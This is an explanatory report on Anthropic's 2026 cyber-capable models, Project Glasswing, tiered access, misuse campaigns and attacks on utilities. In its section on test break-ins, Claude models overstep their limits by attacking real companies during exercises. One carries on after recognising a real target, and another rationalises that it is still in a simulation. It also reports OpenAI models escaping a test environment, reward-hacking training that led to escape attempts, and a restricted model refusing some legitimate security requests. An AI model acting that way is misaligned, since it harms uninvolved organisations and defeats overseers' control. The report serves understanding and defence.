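Until then, Claude had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the change using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times.

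These exploits worked against the engine on its own, without the extra barriers that protect a whole browser. But in a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into an exploit that broke through both the browser's protection and the operating system's.

Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The team graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one (a basic crash) to five (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level three, while Mythos Preview reached level five in ten fully patched programs.

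The model's gains on CyberGym, the set of tasks Anthropic had used to test Sonnet 4.5, were much smaller. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on a Hugging Face forum, gives scores of 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. The jump in exploit-writing worried Anthropic. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, called it one of the main reasons for the limited release, and said they were most concerned that the model could build attacks from start to finish.

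Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old zero-day and several dozen other findings. An attacker with the same model would have needed far less skill and money than before.

Anthropic hadn't trained Claude Mythos specifically for its new cybersecurity abilities. Carlini and colleagues attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. If that is right, other developers will produce similar models whether or not they mean to. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to twelve months.

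The team thought defenders would benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they had with fuzzers. It warned that attackers might gain the advantage in the short run if AI companies released such models carelessly. In May, Anthropic admitted that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

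Outsiders could check little of this at launch, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview also had limits. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That result supports Anthropic's central claim, and the institute had no obvious reason to favour the company.

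### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to Claude Mythos to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It reasoned that fixing their code would reduce the risk for everyone who relied on it.

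The partners could scan their own systems and open-source software, and carry out penetration tests, in which a team with permission attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they gave the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers cope with the change.

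Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. The first update came after 45 days. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run work on this scale, but for the time being the company decided who got access to Claude Mythos.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mythos Preview also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

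Mozilla's results are the most useful because it fixed the flaws it found. It repaired 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

The figure of 10,000 is harder to interpret because Anthropic did not say how many of those flaws the partners had fixed, or how consistently they had judged severity. It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by May. They found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were high or critical.

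In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. In the larger May sample, about three in ten of the confirmed flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. The model is therefore more reliable on whether a flaw exists than on how urgently it needs fixing.

Outside critics focused on how few flaws had been fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity asked whether the project had been an overhyped marketing campaign. He counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source findings. Anthropic (2026) listed 629 fixes on its disclosure dashboard, out of 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by 2 November.

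KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explained the difference. Anthropic's total includes flaws whose maintainers released a patch without replying to the report, while Garrity counted only entries marked as fixed. The larger number is therefore a better estimate of open-source patches, but it is still only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

Neither number covers all of Glasswing. As KIberblick noted, outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla alone reported fixing more flaws in one version of Firefox than Garrity counted for the entire project.

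Garrity also traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He took this as evidence that the company had overstated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. It is also weak evidence of what criminals could do with Mythos Preview, because they didn't have it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the sharp tone.

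### The expansion in June

The first group could be criticised as too narrow. All eleven named launch partners were American, and most were among the richest technology companies in the world. The list did not include allied governments' cyber agencies or the small utilities and hospitals that can least afford security staff. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that many organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

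Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which Anthropic acknowledged had not been well represented before. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't tell how many ran a power grid or a water system.

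Some details came out anyway. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. The newspaper's list of countries, which appears in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, included France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the telecommunications company BT was the first in the UK to confirm that it had joined.

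This largely answered the complaint about allies, at least for countries friendly to the United States, but it helped poorly funded operators much less. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water utility would never affect that many, although an attack on the manufacturer of its pump controller might.

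Starting with manufacturers makes sense because a single patch from one of them can fix a flaw for thousands of towns. But each town must still install the patch, and scanning the manufacturer's code won't show whether a utility has connected its controller to the internet or left the default password in place.

In June, Anthropic launched a separate programme offering up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop reported that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, with additional places for some large local bodies, including special districts that support power and water services. If each small applicant received the maximum, the credits would cover 150 of them.

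SC Media reported that governments in this programme could use Claude Opus 4.8, the programming tool Claude Code and Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. It did not list Mythos. The available tools are still useful, because Anthropic said its public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. A small utility's bigger problem will probably be finding someone to act on the results, and model credits don't cover staff salaries.

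### The government suspends the strongest models

In early June, Anthropic introduced two stronger models, Claude Mythos 5 and the more restricted Claude Fable 5. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security requests. Anthropic was also planning a formal scheme to decide who could use Mythos 5.

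On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that required Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. The directive affected American users too, although governments normally use export controls to stop sensitive technology from going abroad. According to Cyber Security News, every Glasswing partner lost access, which left defenders of critical infrastructure without the most advanced tools the programme had given them. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access as soon as possible.

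Infrastructure defenders regained access to Mythos 5 first. Both models were available again by 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

For a company looking for old flaws in its code, such a gap is mostly an inconvenience, because it can work on the flaws it has already found in the meantime. The gap is worse for a company that relies on the model to spot intruders or respond to an attack, because attackers won't wait for the service to come back. Anthropic had recommended Mythos-class models for this kind of work only ten days earlier.

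The partners had done nothing to cause the suspension, and Anthropic had little power to prevent it. An infrastructure operator can reduce the danger of losing access by keeping its ordinary security tools working and ensuring that its staff can manage without the model. A second supplier would help in a technical failure or a dispute with Anthropic, but would help less against government action if it were also American. OpenAI, the most obvious alternative, had a similar system of vetted access, and Lawfare reported that the company limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

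Relying on Mythos is riskier for partners abroad. A German or Japanese utility that builds its defences around the model depends on decisions by both the US government and Anthropic, and it has little influence over either.

Anthropic continued to widen access after the suspension. In August, it offered Mythos 5's security abilities through its security partners' products and an expanded Cyber Verification Program, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also created a $35 million fund, again in credits, to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities.

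### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's safeguards let ordinary programmers do much security work. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reviewing code, finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code, patching known problems and sorting security alerts among the tasks anyone could do with the public models. The blocks mostly affect specialist work, such as analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works.

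Anthropic restricts that work because attackers also claim to be security testers, as the extortionist and the suspected Chinese state group did in 2025. Accepting every such claim would offer little protection, but rejecting them all would make the model useless to real testers. Through the CVP, Anthropic checks customers' identities and work outside the conversation, then loosens the safeguards for those it approves.

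The original CVP was free, had one level of access, and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Mythos. According to Cycode, a security company that joined it, Anthropic would unblock "high-risk dual-use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, for approved customers, but not activities with little or no defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's updated *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the following conditions.

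| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations only | 25 |

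Defense Access is for security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. An individual needs a paid Claude plan, a government identity document and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Eligibility is much broader than in April, when about 50 organisations had the model. A town's water utility could now apply for itself, although it would have to pay for the model and meet the security requirements, which from 15 December 2026 include phishing-resistant login.

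Applicants for Red Team Access need stronger evidence. A testing firm might show a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability, while a company's own red team must describe its security programme and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Applicants must also run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

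For Specialized Access, organisations must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what the middle tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Even in this tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage.

Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models. This is a little odd, because Anthropic chose many of them to repair their own software but describes the tier as for teams that attack critical systems. The company also says running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the tier, and that Defense Access suits most operators. Early members may therefore keep broader access than a newcomer with the same job would get.

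Anthropic can also turn applicants down because of their location or customers. It considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses the models on a client's systems.

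These checks make it harder to gain access under a false name, but they can't rule out a stolen account or a dishonest employee. The risk grows as more people join. Anthropic appears to have accepted this risk because limiting Mythos to a few hundred organisations would leave most defenders without it. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

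### Anthropic's verdict on Glasswing

Wider access doesn't solve the problem Anthropic described in its May update on the project. Progress in software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, it wrote, but was now limited by how quickly they could check, report and repair them. Serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers, already short of time, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

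Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Claude Security's release, its customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a public Opus model. They could change their code directly, whereas Anthropic had to report open-source flaws privately and usually wait for volunteers to fix them. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

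Three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, were worried about the same delay. Their joint report, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organisations in the near term because they could exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

When Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission on 8 October, it concluded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It gave no measure of that risk. Its patch counts are only a rough substitute, but they are consistent with that conclusion. Three and a half weeks after the launch, Anthropic knew of no patch for about seven in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported.

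## Attacks and incidents in 2026

While Project Glasswing's partners were using Claude Mythos to hunt for flaws, attackers were misusing the weaker Claude models that anyone can buy. Anthropic described this misuse in a statistical study in June and a threat report in September. Other investigators documented attacks, some involving AI, on water and power utilities. In July, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking skills.

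### A study of 832 banned accounts

The threat reports focus on unusual cases, while Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had caught these users through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done and matched it to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations.

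Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the attacker posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the harm that had resulted or could have resulted. They added these factors rather than multiplying them as traditional risk formulas do. With multiplication, a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero, and they wanted to notice people who had, for example, built working malware but not yet used it. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an attack succeeded.

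Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds had it write malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers also used Claude more for work inside compromised networks. For example, its use for finding accounts there rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

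Skill made little difference to how many techniques an attacker used. Anthropic reported that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. A security team that judges intruders by the range of their techniques would therefore struggle to tell a novice from an expert. The count doesn't measure how well attackers used each technique, so it doesn't show that novices were as effective as experts.

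Anthropic could study only the people it had caught, and included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The sample leaves out attackers who hid their purpose well and those who used other companies' models, so the percentages don't describe AI-enabled attackers in general.

Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise in risk, but pointed to the growing use of Claude inside networks as a sign that attackers' behaviour had changed too. Anthropic may also have become better at spotting such use, so it isn't clear from the study how much of the rise is real. The link between lateral movement and high risk is probably also partly a result of the scoring system, which gives such activities a high weight.

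### Three campaigns from the September report

Anthropic drew two main conclusions from the cyber cases in its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to run sophisticated attacks, and AI now does more of the work without supervision. In most of the cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of the attackers used Fable or Mythos.

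GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It stole email from at least eight organisations and a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Anthropic said its findings were consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

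When a security product detected this group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware and retested it until the product no longer detected it, work that people used to do. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders have long relied on new detections to slow attackers down. Anthropic warned that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

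GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations at the victim's expense.

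GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing. The group targeted about 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and government. It copied students' personal data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

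It also had Claude search around the clock for new flaws in security products and network equipment. One of these searches produced more than a dozen unconfirmed zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

These three cases are better evidence of growing autonomy than of unskilled people running complex attacks. The Russian state hackers were skilled long before they used Claude. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The ShinyHunters affiliates belonged to a collective already known for large thefts.

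GTG-50029 is a better example of Anthropic's first conclusion. This French-speaking activist, acting alone, attacked European political parties, media and related organisations in spring 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets, got into at least 14, and published a searchable database of people connected with a political movement. Even in this case, Anthropic didn't establish what the activist could have done without Claude. The cases are fairly clear evidence that one person can now do the work of a team, but weaker evidence that a novice can do the work of an expert.

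More autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. Anthropic noted that people had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation mainly reduces the effort each attack takes, so attackers can go after victims who previously weren't worth it, possibly including a small water utility. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", and Anthropic agreed that none depended on an entirely new technique. Familiar defences can therefore still work, but defenders may have less time to respond when one fails.

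Some groups tried to get at Anthropic's restricted or more heavily protected models. A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities by training its own model on Fable's answers. It gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The restrictions seem to have worked in both cases, but Zhipu's response shows that protecting one model can push misuse towards another.

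### How close the attackers came to infrastructure

Few of the cases in the September report involved critical infrastructure, and they differ in how close the attackers came to physical equipment.

| Group | Infrastructure involved | Furthest point Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Government bodies, mostly Ukrainian and European | Theft of email and identity records |
| GTG-50014 | An airline | Access to systems holding passenger records |
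| GTG-50014 | An energy company | An unconfirmed claim to control customers' car chargers |
| GTG-10007 | Energy organisations, among about 50 targets | No break-in at an energy organisation |
| GTG-30005 | US naval ships | Lists of known flaws in equipment |
| GTG-50027 | Mali's three mobile networks | A surveillance system built for the state |

The government and airline cases involved information rather than the systems that run public services. The theft of a passenger list, for example, is a serious loss of privacy but doesn't stop flights.

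The energy company is the only case in the table in which attackers may have gained control of physical equipment. The criminals claimed they could remotely change the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic did not say it had confirmed this, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Even if the claim is true, controlling home chargers would not give the attackers control of a power station or the grid, although switching a great many chargers at once could perhaps disturb the electricity supply.

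GTG-30005, which Anthropic linked to Iran, was gathering information about US naval forces. It had Claude catalogue known flaws in satellite terminals and industrial control products that ships use. This was preparation at most, and Anthropic reported no attempt to exploit the flaws.

In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant from developing the system further with Claude, but the service had already installed it and could run it without Claude.

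Guru and colleagues added that the suspected Chinese campaign of November 2025 had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries. They did not identify the organisations or say whether the attackers had got beyond office networks. Anthropic's reports therefore still contain no confirmed case of anyone using Claude to tamper with a utility's operational technology.

### A water utility in Mexico

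The September report leaves out an attempt to do that, although it took place within the period covered. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The security firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

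According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to industrial systems. It worked out that the server might lead to the utility's OT and recognised it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no interest in OT. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None of them worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the OT.

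Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program that it kept improving during the intrusion. The GPT models mainly analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Because Dragos could study the attacker's own files instead of relying on Anthropic's description, it had much stronger evidence of what Claude did than outsiders usually have.

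A basic defence, a password, stopped this attempt, but it might have failed if the utility had kept the manufacturer's default. Dragos also stressed that Claude had brought no new methods for attacking industrial equipment. Claude had supplied knowledge that the attacker seemed to lack, identifying the route to the operational technology (OT) within hours. A criminal working without AI might never have realised what the server was for.

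Dragos concluded that utilities need to watch for intruders inside their industrial networks as well as keep them out. The company sells products for that purpose, but five US government agencies also recommended similar monitoring in August.

### Attacks on American and British utilities

Attackers had more success in the United States that summer. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* that a cyberattack had targeted the OT of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota in late July. In the town of Braham, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped working. The national total was higher, according to the headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*.

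The damage appears to have been limited. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026). Axios also cited a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The attack did not affect Britain's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached are still unknown.

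The clearest evidence that AI played a part comes from a warning US agencies issued in August. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to read and change data on Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. PLCs are the kind of device that runs the town's pump. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

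The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying these sites and refining their tools to cause disruption later. They did not name the attackers or the AI model, so there is no basis for assuming it was Claude. Siemens told Smart Industry that the warning described no new vulnerabilities, only new ways to exploit badly configured or poorly protected controllers (*U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*).

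The agencies described preparation for attacks, not the disruption in Minnesota, so these reports don't establish that AI stopped the pump in Braham. Axios reported that the kind of controller in the warning had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Both points make a connection plausible, but neither shows that the hackers needed AI to stop a pump or shut down a plant.

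AI probably helps attackers most with learning how unfamiliar equipment works. Mueller told Axios that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or pore over its manuals before attacking it. In Mexico, Claude read the manuals for the attackers. The agencies also warned that AI was dramatically reducing the time and expertise needed to write working attack scripts for industrial systems.

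Their advice to utilities was mostly familiar and included taking controllers off the internet, setting passwords, installing patches and watching for unusual commands. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that AI gives attackers speed and reach, but that infrastructure operators have struggled for years with exposed equipment and difficult patching.

### Claude's break-ins during tests

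The attacks above were deliberate, but Claude also broke into real systems during Anthropic's own tests, when nobody intended it to. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

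In each case, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models.

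Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and when Claude had trouble reaching its intended target, it attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

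Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public code-sharing website. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' date was 2026.

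In the last incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after determining that the company was unrelated to the exercise. The model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic saw its stopping as a possible sign of improvement, but cautioned that three incidents under different conditions were not a proper comparison.

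Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the affected organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents also show how easily a capable model can get into a poorly protected system without finding a new flaw.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It found the incident while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its original search had missed some runs with internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

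Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledged both kinds of failure. It thought the models had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task, and might have explained away evidence that their targets were real. This account is more convincing, because the open connection explains how Claude reached the internet but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company.

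Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and introduced several protections before resuming the tests. If a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, a new classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asked outside testers to keep tests off the internet by default, tell Claude exactly which systems it may attack, and monitor it as it works. It also asked them to check that each exercise is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target may look for another.

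Anthropic also suspected that its training had contributed. Some training tasks can accidentally reward a model for cheating, and in April the company had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for this or other defects. To test the effect of such tasks, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, it tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the public models they tested misbehaved less. The experiment supports Anthropic's suspicion, but it doesn't establish that flawed training caused the real incidents.

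These incidents matter for defenders because organisations that Anthropic approves for Mythos 5 also use it without the usual cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for these organisations. A utility that asks Claude to test its office network will need to make sure that Claude can't reach the controllers. If the model mistook a working pump for part of an exercise, it could cut off a town's water even with no attacker involved.

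## Anthropic's reasons for starting with critical infrastructure

Anthropic gave its reasons for the Cyber Mission informally, in a few sentences of the October announcement. The table reconstructs them as five numbered premises, alongside quotations from Anthropic. The last quotation comes from Johnson's reporting.

| Premise, as reconstructed | Anthropic's words | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers can misuse frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. | "Frontier models can be misused to exploit vulnerabilities and conduct cyber operations" | Anthropic's threat reports, with some outside investigations |
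| 2. State-backed groups have spent years getting into important systems so that they can disrupt them. | "spent years gaining footholds in these systems" | Government investigations |
| 3. Defenders lack money and staff. | "severe resource shortages" | Government inspections and outside analysts |
| 4. Finding flaws has become easier, but confirming and fixing them has not kept up. | "easier than ever to find vulnerabilities" | Project Glasswing |
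| 5. Models can help defenders repair weaknesses before attackers use them. | "help find and repair weaknesses before those weaknesses are used" | Glasswing and the water plant experiment |

Only the claim about misuse relies mainly on the threat reports. Most of the argument would apply equally to a bank or an online shop. Infrastructure stands out because state hackers have prepared to disrupt it and because the harm could be severe. Anthropic mentions that harm only briefly, in referring to attackers cutting off power or making water unsafe.

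The argument also depends on Anthropic's unstated assumption that the weaknesses a model can help repair account for a good share of the danger. Several of the objections below are about that assumption.

### Misuse and the limited window

Few people dispute that attackers can misuse frontier models. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's threat reports, but Dragos also studied the Mexican attacker's files, and US agencies found AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. It is harder to say how soon attackers will have models as strong as Claude Mythos, and so how long defenders have to prepare.

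In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wrote that defenders had "a limited window" and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. They asked AI companies to give infrastructure defenders model access, significant funding, training and hands-on help. Anthropic offered some of this through the CIDP in October.

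The signatories gave no data to support their prediction, and many of them sell AI models or security products. They also made no commitments and set no deadlines, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out.

Cybersecurity leaders from six agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) had been just as blunt in June. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They published no data either, but they have no products to sell, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

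Tests of open-weight models provide firmer evidence. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't ban users or watch for misuse. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found the same on narrow cyber tasks.

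CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be closer to those of a model from December 2025, so Zhipu may have caught up faster in cybersecurity than overall. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months.

Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, went further. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu achieved this by giving the same underlying model more training, and that it delayed the open release to complete its safety work.

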